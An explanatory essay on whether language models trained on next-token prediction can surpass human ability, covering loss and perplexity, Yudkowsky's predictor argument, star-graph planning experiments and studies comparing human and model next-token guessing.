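# Can a model trained only to predict the next token learn strategies no human has used?

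## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that continues text. In the first and longest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in a very large body of text, most of it written by people, given everything so far. Whether a model trained this way can do more than people do, and in particular find strategies no person has used, depends partly on what the training rewards. It also depends on what "more than people do" means, since the phrase has at least three meanings.

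### How next-token prediction works

The unit that a model reads and predicts is the token: a word, part of a word, a group of digits or a symbol such as a comma. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically tens of thousands or more. Given the words "I really like", the model assigns a probability to every token in that vocabulary, so that "chocolate" might get 1/4, "you" a little less and "seventeen" almost nothing. To write, the program picks one token from this list, adds it to the text and runs again. (A setting called temperature governs how strongly the pick favours the likeliest token.)

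*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how training works. The model's weights, which are its adjustable numbers, start at random values. The model takes a stretch of real text and gives probabilities for each token in turn. A formula converts the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next into one measure of error, the loss. Backpropagation then calculates which way to nudge each weight to make the true text more likely, and the cycle repeats on more text. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. The model always predicts from the true preceding text, not from its own earlier guesses, so a bad guess at one token doesn't affect the next.

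The loss for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 1/4 and "chocolate" came next, the loss is −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits, or about 1.39 nats with natural logarithms. Raising the base of the logarithm to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, here 2² ≈ e^1.39 ≈ 4, which is the number of equally likely options that would leave the same uncertainty. Confident mistakes produce a large loss, since the loss is 0 for a token given probability 1 but about 10 bits for one given 1/1000.

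For a whole text, the loss is the average over its tokens:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens), summed over the T tokens.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". With invented probabilities of 1/8 for "really", 1/2 for "like" and 1/4 for "chocolate", the losses are 3, 1 and 2 bits. They average 2 bits, which again gives a perplexity of 4, although only one of the three tokens had a probability of 1/4.

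Greene uses bits and Raschka uses nats, while "cross-entropy loss" and "log-perplexity" are two names for the same average. The choice of logarithm changes the loss figure but not the perplexity. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news article, gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a sample of OpenAI's own source code. That is a perplexity of about 2.7 if the figure is in nats, as Raschka reads OpenAI's chart, or about 2 if it is in bits. Models also split text into tokens differently, so per-token averages are hard to compare across model families.

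Greene avoids the second difficulty by measuring bits per byte of raw text, and uses this measure to show that a predictor is also a compressor, because text takes fewer bits to store when the predictions are better. On English news articles from 2026, the standard compression program zstd needed 2.47 bits per byte. The largest of the three Qwen3 models Greene tried needed 0.60, though that figure leaves out the size of the model itself, which would far exceed the saving on so small a file. Greene chose articles published a year after the models were released, so the models can't have memorised them. The low figure must come from regularities that the models learned from older text and that still held in the new articles.

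The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that "I could do with a cup of" continues with "tea" three times in four and with "coffee" once in four. A model that assigns them probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 has an average loss of 0.81 bits. With 0.9 and 0.1, the average loss rises to 0.94 bits, and if the model gives "tea" a probability of 1, the loss is infinite the first time "coffee" appears. The probabilities that minimise the loss depend on how often each continuation occurs, not on how good it is. If a third of writers misspell a word in a given setting, the lowest loss comes from giving the misspelling a probability of one third.

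A loss of 0.81 bits is the lowest possible only for a model with no other information. If an earlier paragraph mentions that the speaker grew up in Naples, a model that can use the hint will get a lower loss. Any knowledge that narrows down what comes next therefore lowers the loss.

### Pretraining, post-training and the word "only"

Researchers call this first stage pretraining, and they call a model that has had no other training a base model. A base model is designed only to continue text, so after a question it may produce an answer or four more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training is all later training. Some of it is still prediction, on examples of the behaviour the developer wants. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, such as writing a program that passed its tests. In *Measuring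 model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) lists solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful, honest and harmless assistant among the things that Anthropic's models learn in post-training.

Reinforcement learning could take a model past its human examples. When the model tries something that appears in no text and it works, training makes the model more likely to do it again. Nearly every public assistant has had such training, so when one of them does something that no person has done, this doesn't show whether prediction alone could have produced the behavior.

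Post-training can add a lot to a model's capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had nearly equal pretraining loss, yet o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference between OpenAI's published loss figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A change in how the models split text into tokens may distort part of that comparison. Epoch AI, which tracks the best scores on an index of capabilities, found that growth nearly doubled from April 2024, roughly when laboratories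 turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, though timing alone is weak evidence that these methods caused the faster growth.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes more of a model's intelligence to pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that other methods are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) describes OpenAI's first successes with reasoning models, in mid-2023, as unlocking an ability that pretrained models already had. Raschka similarly holds that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

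These two positions conflict less than they seem to. If two models have equal pretraining loss but unequal test scores, later training made a difference to what they did when tested. The scores don't show whether that training built a new ability or brought out one the model already had (elicitation), so comparing finished assistants won't settle what prediction alone can teach. Better evidence comes from base models, small models trained on a single kind of data, and studies of mechanisms that directly help a model predict.

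Pretraining has also kept improving, though it has received less attention. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) looked at OpenAI's loss figures for 13 base models on code kept out of their training. They found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

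People who say a language model has "gone beyond" humans may mean that it scores higher, that it works differently inside, or that it does something new.

Above-human performance means scoring better on a task than the people in the comparison, as a pocket calculator does at multiplication. Showing it requires a human baseline from people who did the same task with the same information and scoring. The choice of people matters because a model can beat passers-by and lose to specialists. A commenter on the online essay *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* pointed out that human experts specialise, so a system that only equalled the best expert in each field would be far more capable than any one person, though it would not have outperformed any of those experts in their own field.

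A non-human method is an internal way of computing an answer that, as far as anyone knows, people do not use for that task. The method can differ without giving a better result. A dishwasher cleans plates with jets of hot water, where a person uses a sponge, and the plates may come out no cleaner. Evidence of a non-human method has to come from inside the model, because two very different computations can give the same output. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that examines what a model's components compute. Asking the model how it got its answer is no substitute, just as asking a person would not reveal what their neurons are doing. The training objective is also a poor guide. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that inferring a model's thinking from its objective confuses two levels: evolution selected human beings for survival and reproduction, but a person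 doing a sum is thinking about numbers.

That last comparison makes it hard to call a method non-human. The same essay compares the odd geometry that researchers have found inside Claude with work on the brain cells that track a person's location. Those cells also seem to use high-dimensional geometric structures, though people aren't aware of them. A model's lowest-level workings will nearly always look alien next to the steps a person can describe. A fair comparison would examine the model and the person at the same level, but for many tasks nobody knows enough about the human side to do that.

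A novel strategy is a course of action in the model's output that no one in its training data took. It need not be better than known strategies or take unusual skill to find. For example, a commuter might use ordinary map-reading to find a route to the station through back alleys that nobody has tried, and that route may well be slower than the usual one.

None of the three claims implies another. The calculator outperforms people without devising any strategy, since its designers fixed every step in advance. Its binary circuits also work in a way that people don't, but outperforming people doesn't require that. A program that did long multiplication column by column, as schools teach it, and never dropped a carry would beat people by their own method. The dishwasher has only an unfamiliar method, and the commuter has only the new route.

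The evidence for novelty is the hardest to get, because it requires checking that the strategy appears nowhere in the training data. A large model's training text is too big to read and often unpublished. Searching for the exact words isn't enough, since the same plan may appear in different words or in another setting. Researchers can train a model on data that they control completely, or test it on material written after its training text ends, as Greene did with the news articles. But a late date guarantees only that the text is new, and an article from 2026 can still follow a pattern that is decades old.

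The training data may also contain strategies that no human has used. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any person. If the training text includes games that Stockfish played against itself, a model that predicts them well enough will produce moves that no human would have found, but it will have learned them by imitation. The stricter and more interesting question is whether a model can learn strategies that neither people nor machines supplied.

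One intuition is that a model trained to imitate people cannot surpass them, because once it reproduced human writers perfectly, it would have nothing left to gain from knowing what they did not. Another is that a predictor must model whatever produced the text, including both the writers and the world they were reporting on, so predicting a text may even be harder than writing it. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* supports the second view in part. It argues that human authorship does not limit the abilities that the training loss rewards, but leaves open whether a real model, with limited size and training, would get past the human level.

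## Prime factors and hashes: is predicting text harder than writing it?

In the short, much-debated post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, argues against the intuition that a model trained to imitate people cannot surpass them. BabyBeluga, a commenter on the post, had heard this view from skilled Google engineers, who thought that even huge networks would stop at human level because the internet is at human level.

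### The argument and its examples

The loss rewards only the token that actually came next, so a model gets no credit for predicting a believable alternative. A person asked to make up some random words can say anything and it will be a human answer, but a predictor has to work out which made-up word that person will say next. Yudkowsky concludes that no law limits the intelligence a predictor needs to the intelligence of whoever produced the text. Where predicting is harder than writing, training keeps rewarding improvement after the model has matched the writer. Yudkowsky also concludes that, because the task is both different from being a human and harder, it would be surprising if the models ended up thinking the way humans do.

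The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. It probably also contains lists of hashes, each followed by its plaintext. A hash function scrambles a text into a short string of fixed length. Anyone can compute the string from the text quickly, but if the function is well designed, the only practical way to recover the text is to try one text after another until one matches. In both lists, the writer did the easy computation and then put the result first.

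Other examples involve the world outside the text. Scientists don't have to foresee their results, because they run the experiment and write down what happened. A model predicting the results from the methods section has no experiment to look at. Neuroscientists have since tested models on this kind of prediction. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives a medical version, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors write up patients with a disease that nobody understands, and one note records that a bat farmer came in with a cough and then developed a fever. The doctor only had to record the fever. A model can predict it to some extent because coughs and fevers often occur together, but to do much better it would need something like a theory of the disease.

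In an earlier essay, *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, Cleo Nardo bases the whole argument on what causes text. Nardo says it is better to imagine that the entire universe wrote the internet, with humans as the parts that touch the keyboard. This is a reply to the view that a model need not learn the genome of the next pandemic virus, because nobody knows that genome and so it appears in no text. Yudkowsky quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who put the idea more briefly by saying that learning to predict text means learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow".

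Less obviously, predicting a human mistake can also be harder than making it. Suppose a pupil who always forgets to carry writes 47 + 38 = 75. The pupil needs no insight to make this mistake, but someone predicting the answer has to notice the habit from earlier sums and apply it to this one. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who plays a person, errors included. She can reproduce every error without being as error-prone as the character. Prediction can also be harder because people may spend days polishing a passage, while the model has to predict each token in one pass through its layers.

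### One line, worked through

Suppose a line in the list of primes reads "8633, 89, 97", and the model reads each digit as one token. Whoever made the list picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them. The predictor sees 8633 first and has to find a factor before it can predict "89". The schoolbook method is to try the primes in order. The square root of 8633 is just under 93, so there are at most 24 primes to try, and 89 is the last. A shortcut is to notice that 8633 is 16 less than 93², so it equals 93² − 4², which is (93 − 4) × (93 + 4).

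Once the model has read "89", the rest of the line is much easier to predict, since 8633 ÷ 89 = 97. A model that gave each of the ten digits the same chance would have a loss of 3.3 bits per digit, or 6.6 bits for the last two digits. If it knew only that the answer was one of the 21 two-digit primes, its loss would be about 4.4 bits. A model that can divide would have almost no loss. So only "89" requires factoring, and if the list gave the primes first, as "89, 97, 8633", no part of the line would require more than multiplication.

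The order of information in a text can therefore make it harder to predict than to write. Tom Shlomi, another commenter, generalized this point: a predictor that always saw causes before effects could do no better than the process it was predicting, but texts often give the outcome before the details. Shlomi's extreme case is a text that lists the outputs of logic circuits before their inputs. A perfect predictor of that text could solve any puzzle whose answers are easy to check, however hard they are to find. Shlomi thought no real model would come close, because of limits on training and architecture rather than on the loss.

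With larger primes, predicting the text becomes much harder than writing it. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no publicly known method lets ordinary computers recover them from the product in any practical time, and RSA encryption depends on that difficulty. Yudkowsky grants that GPT won't succeed with primes of any significant size.

Yudkowsky also uses the lists to distinguish predicting a particular text from producing a realistic one. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network produces samples and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. A GAN producing lines like "8633, 89, 97" could choose the primes first and then print their product. Yudkowsky therefore claims that GPTs are trained on a much harder task than GANs. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that the comparison fails if the GAN has to continue a given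 text, because a generator that is given 8633 can't choose its primes either.

### From incentive to learning

The loss can reward a skill that training doesn't produce, because training changes the weights in small steps, each meant to lower the loss a little. A skill is easier to learn if it often improves predictions and if learning only part of it still improves them somewhat.

Text like the list of primes is rare, so learning to predict it barely lowers the average loss. If digits like those of "97" make up one token in a billion, a model that learns to predict them saves about 3 billionths of a bit per token. Suppose instead that commas are one token in 25 and that predicting them slightly better saves a hundredth of a bit each time. That saves 0.0004 bits per token, more than 100,000 times as much. The loss also doesn't depend on which tokens people care about. Ward A, also commenting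 on the post, gave the example of a sentence beginning "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". A human reader sees a question about geography, but the loss gives the country's name no more weight than the word "rainy".

A model can still learn a rarely needed skill if it helps predict other text. Division also helps with invoices, recipes and homework, and those gains add up, but factoring has fewer other uses. A commenter on *GPTs are predictors not imitators* suggested that a model may also reach the same score more easily by memorising hard sequences that appear more than once in training. Two different two-digit primes can be paired in only 210 ways, so a model could memorise the line for every pair and never factor anything. With three-digit primes there are 10,153 pairs, and memorising them soon stops being the easier option.

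Partial reward is at least as important. *Implications of predicting the next token*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, puts the prediction problems on the web on a scale from a teenager repeating one word to a SHA256 hash followed by its plaintext. Base64, a standard way of writing any data in 64 letters, digits and symbols, falls somewhere in between. Each group of four Base64 characters decodes to three bytes independently of the rest, so a model can learn the code piece by piece and get a lower loss with every piece. Division can also be learned in parts. The last digits of 8633 and 89 are enough to determine the last digit of 97, because 7 is the only digit that gives a number ending in 3 when multiplied by 9. A model that had learned only this rule would save 3.3 of the 6.6 bits.

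A sound hash function offers no such parts. If the plaintext is twenty random lowercase letters, guessing it incurs a loss of about 94 bits, so a model that could reverse the hash would reduce its loss by fourteen times as much as it does by predicting "97". But cryptographers design these functions so that similar texts give unrelated hashes and partial knowledge of the method reveals nothing about the plaintext, so no small change to the weights brings the model closer to reversing the hash. The model can learn only what a hash looks like. A commenter found that a GPT model asked to hash a word produced a string that had the right length and kind of characters but was otherwise nonsense.

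GPT-style models are also limited in how many steps they can take, because they pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Yudkowsky loosely put this at 200 serial steps for GPT-4. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, an essay otherwise optimistic about such models, concedes that retraining can't remove this limit while the architecture stays the same. There will always be some arithmetic problem with numbers too large for the steps available. A model that writes out its working gets more steps, because it runs again for every token it writes. It can't do this in pretraining, where it has to predict the text as given, and the text goes straight from "8633," to "89".

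### The star-graph experiment

The list of primes is a poor test of what a model can learn in training, because it combines a rare skill with a hard one. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan removed both difficulties in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). They built small star-shaped networks of numbered points, with several arms of equal length running from a central point. The model reads the connections in shuffled order, then the centre and the end point of one arm. It must then write the path from the centre to that end point.

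This is easy for a person with a pencil. Suppose the centre is 12 and the end point is 31. The list shows that 31 is joined to 7, 7 to 40, and 40 to 12, so the path is 12, 40, 7, 31. Working backwards from the end involves no choices, whereas someone starting at the centre has to pick an arm.

Models trained on next-token prediction picked the right arm about as often as random guessing would, or about one time in five when there were five arms. They failed because training gives the model the true text so far. When it has to predict the 7, it already has 12 and 40, so it only has to look up which new point is joined to 40. This lookup works for every step except the first. Once the model has learned it, predicting the later steps no longer trains it to plan, and the first step alone is too hard to learn from. The line of primes has the same structure, because the model already has "89" when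 it has to predict "97".

With five arms, a model that guesses the first step adds 2.3 bits to its loss on every example. Despite this large and constant incentive, the models didn't learn the skill. The architecture was capable of the task, because models learned it when the researchers had them write the path in reverse, from the end to the centre. In some settings, models also succeeded when the researchers hid the true path during training, so that the models had to predict all of it at once.

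This differs from an older objection by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which a commenter relayed under *GPTs are predictors not imitators*. LeCun argued that when a model writes at length, each token may take it slightly further from the human text it was trained on, and its errors then compound. Another commenter doubted this, since prompts already differ from the training text and models cope with them. In the star graphs, the problem arises earlier because the model never learns how to choose the first step, so writing more carefully can't fix it.

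Later work has narrowed the result. Arvid Frydenlund's *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) traced the failure to too much supervision from the easy later steps, and found several changes to the task and training that let the same type of model solve it. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically* (2025), Shahriar Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues had models memorise one large star graph during training, whereas the original experiment put a new graph in every prompt. Models trained on next-token prediction could then find the first step even towards end points whose paths they had not been trained on. The models had arranged the points internally so that those on the same arm lay close together, which reduced a search of many steps to a single step.

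*Roll the Dice & Look Before You Leap* (2025), by Nagarajan, Chen Henry Wu and others, is closer to the question of new strategies. It used simple artificial tasks that require original output, such as finding unused connections in a network of facts. Models trained to predict several tokens at once produced more varied and original answers than models trained to predict one token at a time. These studies used small models and toy problems, and web text contains many kinds of clue that a star graph lacks. But they show that training can fail to teach a skill that is rewarded and learnable, and that whether it fails depends on details such as the order of the text.

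### Replies to Yudkowsky

Most of the critics who replied to Yudkowsky accepted that human ability is not a ceiling for GPTs. They objected to Yudkowsky's claim that it is "naked mathematical truth" that GPTs are trained on a harder task than being an actual human. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, answered that human brains also face a prediction task with no upper limit. Among other things, a brain predicts its next sensory input, and doing so perfectly would require understanding everything in the universe that can be understood. Kulveit mentions a friend who needed a predictive model of enormous numbers of particle collisions to make sense of Large Hadron Collider data for the paper on the Higgs particle. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* relies on the same theory of the brain, predictive coding, in which the brain adjusts its connections towards whatever would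 have best predicted the latest sensation.

If both tasks are unlimited, neither is harder, and the useful comparison is between what the two systems achieve with limited resources. Kulveit calls this a problem of "cognitive economy". A model with finite capacity has to use it where it lowers the loss most. Modelling a person in enough detail to foresee a made-up word would be a very poor use of that capacity, as would modelling them in such detail to predict many of their errors. Kulveit divides errors into systematic ones, which a model can often predict most simply by going through the same faulty process, and random ones, which are about as predictable as lottery numbers. On this account, the simplest way to predict the pupil's 75 is to add without carrying, as the pupil did.

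Christiano made a related point with an invented version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet a player who ignores the encrypted message and picks at random still wins a third of the time, which takes no mathematical skill. The difficulty of a perfect score is therefore little evidence of how capable a system is when it scores far below that. Christiano thought that reaching GPT-4's loss on GPT-4's task was probably much easier than doing as well as a human at the human task.

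Critics also questioned whether a harder task implies a different way of thinking. A later reviewer, commenting below *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, pointed out that an argument that models think differently should depend on whether their task is different, not on how hard it is. Even a different task doesn't settle whether they think differently. Kulveit held that a model's limits could push it either towards human ways of thinking or towards very non-human ways of predicting what people write. Christiano did expect models to think in ways very unlike humans, but asked how much of their useful thinking comes from copying human steps. One test is to ask a model to predict how a news story turns out, and also to predict what a person would write while reasoning through the same story. If the second request gives better answers, part of the model's ability comes from reasoning steps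 it learned from people. Christiano thought each request would do better in some respects.

Yudkowsky replied that the post had never compared the two tasks at their theoretical limits. It was aimed at people who think that learning to imitate humans can't require any ability that humans lack. Another participant in the discussion took the post to mean that the task is harder than being human in the sense that it can be done better than humans do it, like chess or calculating the digits of pi. On this reading, training an AI on the task still rewards improvement beyond human competence. Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant this. None of the replies refutes this claim about incentives, but it is a much weaker claim, since by this standard almost every task is harder than being human.

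One commenter doubted that the weaker claim was worth making. The commenter said nobody had shown that these architectures, at a realistic size and with a realistic amount of text, could become such good predictors, and that it was up to Yudkowsky to make this plausible. That is a fair demand of anyone forecasting what models will do, but it is less fair as a criticism of the argument about the ceiling, which only has to show that human authorship of the text is no reason to expect a limit.

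### Predictors and simulators

The post's closing line also rejects a third description of language models, as simulators. The term comes from *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, published on the site of Conjecture, an AI safety company. On this view, a model learns rules for how text unfolds, and the characters in its output are distinct from the model in the way that a rock is distinct from the laws of physics it obeys. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* gives an example. If GPT-3 writes that it likes you, it is predicting what a certain character would say, and if that character were Darth Vader, it would write that it wants to destroy you.

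Yudkowsky objects that a predictor need not be like the thing it predicts. Someone predicting how a flint handaxe will chip does not first become able to behave like any handaxe and then choose the right one. Identifying a writer precisely enough to foresee the next word may also be harder than writing the word. But janus did not claim that the model runs a detailed copy of each author. *Implications of predicting the next token* defends janus's essay by arguing that a prediction has to be based on something, and that the model seems to have learned a rough, lossy "physics" of text. It leans towards the view that models represent whatever processes in the world produce text, not only human authors, because they imitate the output of Python interpreters and Unix command lines fairly well, and no person composed that output word by word.

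Part of the dispute is about what "GPT" refers to, as a commenter on the 2023 post noticed. The trained network on its own is a predictor. Running it repeatedly generates a story or conversation that develops over time, which can reasonably be called a "simulation". The two writers agree about the limit on what a model can learn from a dataset. In a passage quoted under *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, janus argues that the limit is the structure of the world implied by all the data together, not the ability of the most capable person in the dataset. Janus adds that extracting this structure may not be easy.

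On the simulator view, a model that predicts a mediocre planner well will write mediocre plans, even if predicting them took more ability than the planner had. *Implications of predicting the next token* describes a player of AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3, who could escape from any scene by calling for "the chopper". A Vietnam-era helicopter would arrive, whatever the story had been about, because the phrase suggested a war story and the model continued it as one. A base model's output depends on the kind of text it appears to be continuing, so an above-human ability might never show unless the context calls for it.

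Yudkowsky is right that the training objective doesn't limit models to human ability, because some text is harder to predict than to write. But his second conclusion, that models will therefore think unlike people, doesn't follow from the difficulty of the task. Nor does the lack of a limit show that any model has exceeded human ability, even at next-token prediction, where people can be tested by guessing the next word of the same text.

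## People and models playing the same word-guessing game

Few of the human scores cited before 2022 came from testing people and models on the same task. A 2020 talk by Steve Omohundro put human perplexity at about 12 and GPT-3's at 20.5, which would make people the better predictors. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced the figure of 12 to a 2017 study in which people rated how human sentences seemed, rather than predicting words. The researchers had fitted a curve to the ratings and perplexities of some early models, then extended it far beyond the best of them to estimate human perplexity. OpenAI put human perplexity at 1 to 2 on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word depends on broad context, but cited no source. The closest to a direct comparison used a podcast transcript, in which 50 people together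 guessed 28% of the next words correctly and GPT-2 guessed 36%.

Shlegeris and three co-authors, working mainly at the AI safety lab Redwood Research, ran what they believe was the first like-for-like comparison of people and language models at guessing the next token in ordinary web text.

### Guessing one token at a time

In the first game, players worked through a passage from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. At each point, they entered the token they thought most likely to come next, then saw the correct one. Sixty people, paid $30 an hour, made 18,530 guesses. Some were Redwood staff or advisers, and the rest came from a Facebook group. On average they got 29% right, while GPT-3 got 56% on the same text. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has 125 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, beat every player.

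The researchers first described the work in an online post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, in which GPT-3 scored lower, at 49%. In that version, one person did beat a different model with 125 million weights, but on only 70 guesses, too few to rule out luck.

Practice made little difference to people's scores. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took them about five hours, and they scored between 26% and 32%. Over 500 guesses, chance can easily move a score by two points either way, so the differences among these seven may be mostly due to chance.

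A player who commented on the post listed two near misses: "deserved" where the text had "earned", and "drive" where it had "dedication". Someone who guesses like this has understood the passage, but the game counts both guesses as wrong.

### Estimating a person's perplexity

Accuracy depends only on the top guess, whereas training scores a model on the probability it gave to the true token. That probability is hard to measure for a person, because nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities at every step, and asking only about the true token would reveal the answer.

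The second game therefore asked for comparisons. A player read up to 120 tokens of a web page, saw two candidates for the next token, and said how likely it was that the first was the real one, choosing from 11 answers between 1% and 99%. In one example, a news story from Maggie Valley, North Carolina, broke off after "The marketing director for the", and the candidates were "Prairie" and "Hay". (Maggie Valley is in Haywood County, so "Hay" was probably right, as the first part of a longer name.)

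Comparisons are enough because probabilities add up to 1. Write h(x) for the probability that a person gives to token x, and let y be the true token. Then

1/h(y) = Σ h(x)/h(y), summed over every token x in the vocabulary.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens and the true one was "tea". If a player thought "coffee" was half as likely as "tea" and "soup" a quarter as likely, the ratios to "tea", including its own ratio of 1, would add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75. The player's probability for "tea" would then be 1/1.75, or about 57%.

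With a real vocabulary, the sum has 50,000 terms, most of them tiny. The researchers estimated it from about ten terms per passage, using GPT-2 small, an early model with 117 million weights, to supply the rival tokens. GPT-2 small supplies likely tokens more often, which would make a plain average wrong, so the researchers divided each ratio by the probability GPT-2 small gave that token. If it gave "tea" 1/2 and the other two tokens 1/4 each, the divided ratios would be 2, 2 and 1. Their average, weighted by how often each token comes up, is again 1.75.

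Taking the rivals from a model created a new difficulty. A player who thought that GPT-2 small wrote exactly like the web would have no way to tell the real token from the generated one, and would answer 50% every time. The researchers fixed this through the scoring. They multiplied the usual logarithmic reward by g, the probability that GPT-2 small gave to the correct token. From the player's point of view, the chance that x is the real token is proportional to h(x)g(y), and the chance that y is real is proportional to h(y)g(x). The expected reward for answering p is then proportional to

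g(x)g(y) × [h(x) log p + h(y) log(1 − p)].

The part in front of the bracket doesn't depend on p, so the best answer is p = h(x)/(h(x) + h(y)). The researchers could work out the ratio they needed from that answer. The website gave players a simpler instruction, which was to play as if the rival were a random token.

Fifty-four people played, and those who finished a set of questions supplied 1,640 comparisons at 120 points in the text. The resulting human perplexity was above the range of 7 to 60 per token implied by the work of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. GPT-Neo-125M had a perplexity of about 29 on a similar collection of text, and GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, had about 12.

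Shannon's range comes from an experiment around 1950 in which people guessed a text letter by letter. He estimated that English carries 0.6 to 1.3 bits of information per character, and a token averages 4.5 characters. His two guessers, Mary Shannon and the engineer Barnard Oliver, may have been better or more practised than Redwood's players. Matthew Barnett commented on the post that Shannon was trying to estimate the limit for an ideal predictor, and that a later experiment in which people bet money on the next letter gave a higher figure, in line with Redwood's.

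The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Using so few rival tokens tends to make the estimated perplexity too low. In tests with about 40 rivals per passage on models whose true loss they knew, the researchers found errors of up to half a bit, much less than the gap between people and models. Confusion about the scoring and people's difficulty stating precise probabilities probably made the players look worse than they are. When the researchers rounded all the answers more coarsely, the models' perplexity rose a lot but the human figure hardly changed, which suggests that the players' finer distinctions carried little information. The calculation also assumes that everyone shares the same probabilities, which the researchers themselves call dubious in their post.

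In 2022 Shlegeris and colleagues concluded that people were worse at these comparisons than a model with only two layers. Their 2024 journal version, published after reviewers asked for more checks, makes the milder claim that people are worse than GPT-2 small.

### Was it a fair contest?

One of those checks dealt with unfamiliar tokens. Models train on fragments like "Hay" from the start, whereas the players had never needed to think about where a tokeniser cuts a word. When the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap in accuracy shrank considerably. They couldn't tell how much of this was due to the fragments, because the filter also removes many rare proper names, and models have the advantage of knowing how often such names occur. That advantage is legitimate, since knowing names is part of predicting text, but it comes more from memory than from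 reasoning.

Roger later wrote under the post that the original results had been slightly overstated. But he remained confident that people do much worse than the smallest base models in practical use, such as StableLM-1.6B.

Another commenter compared the game with Go, where the people who lost to the program AlphaGo had trained for years and were the best of a large population. Nobody has trained like that to guess tokens. The paper's answer is that a practised person might beat GPT-2 small or GPT-Neo-1.3B, but even the best would be very unlikely to beat a much larger model. This is plausible given the size of the gap, though five hours of practice isn't enough to settle the question.

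One commenter objected more radically that the game doesn't measure human prediction at all. They argued that much of the brain learns by predicting its input, so its language areas may predict words very well even if people can't turn those predictions into percentages and mouse clicks. They thought the game was as unfair to people as giving GPT-3 a robot body and asking it to play through a screen would be to GPT-3. They proposed estimating people's hidden perplexity from how well they read, write and do mathematics, which at the time would have put people level with the models or ahead.

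Others replied that the way people do mathematics may have little to do with predicting text. One suggested that a brain has good reason to predict what a speaker means, but very little reason to predict which of two synonyms the speaker will pick. Perplexity depends heavily on predicting the exact word. If this suggestion is right, people could be far better than GPT-3 at predicting what matters in a conversation, even if no circuit in their brains could match its perplexity.

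Nobody in the exchange could measure the hidden ability, if it exists. The game does show above-human performance in the ordinary sense, because people and models saw the same text and were scored the same way. But evidence that doesn't depend on stated guesses would be useful.

### Evidence from reading times

People read predictable words faster, so the time they spend on each word is evidence of what they expected. To test whether a model's predictions match readers' expectations, researchers calculate each word's surprisal, which is the model's loss on that word, and measure how well it accounts for reading times. Until about 2022, models that predicted words better usually fit reading times better, but after that the relationship reversed.

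Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested how well surprisal from 17 language models predicts human reading times. The models came from three families and had between 124 million and 66 billion weights. One set of reading times came from 181 people who pressed a key to reveal each word of ten stories. The other came from eye-tracking ten people as they read 67 newspaper editorials. The researchers first fitted a statistical model using simple influences such as word length, then measured how much adding surprisal improved the fit. In all three families, surprisal from the smallest model improved the fit most, and the improvement shrank with each larger model.

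The larger models erred mainly by giving too much probability to names, other nouns and adjectives on which readers slowed down. The largest model's surprisal on these words was typically more than 2 bits below the smallest's, so it gave them over four times the probability.

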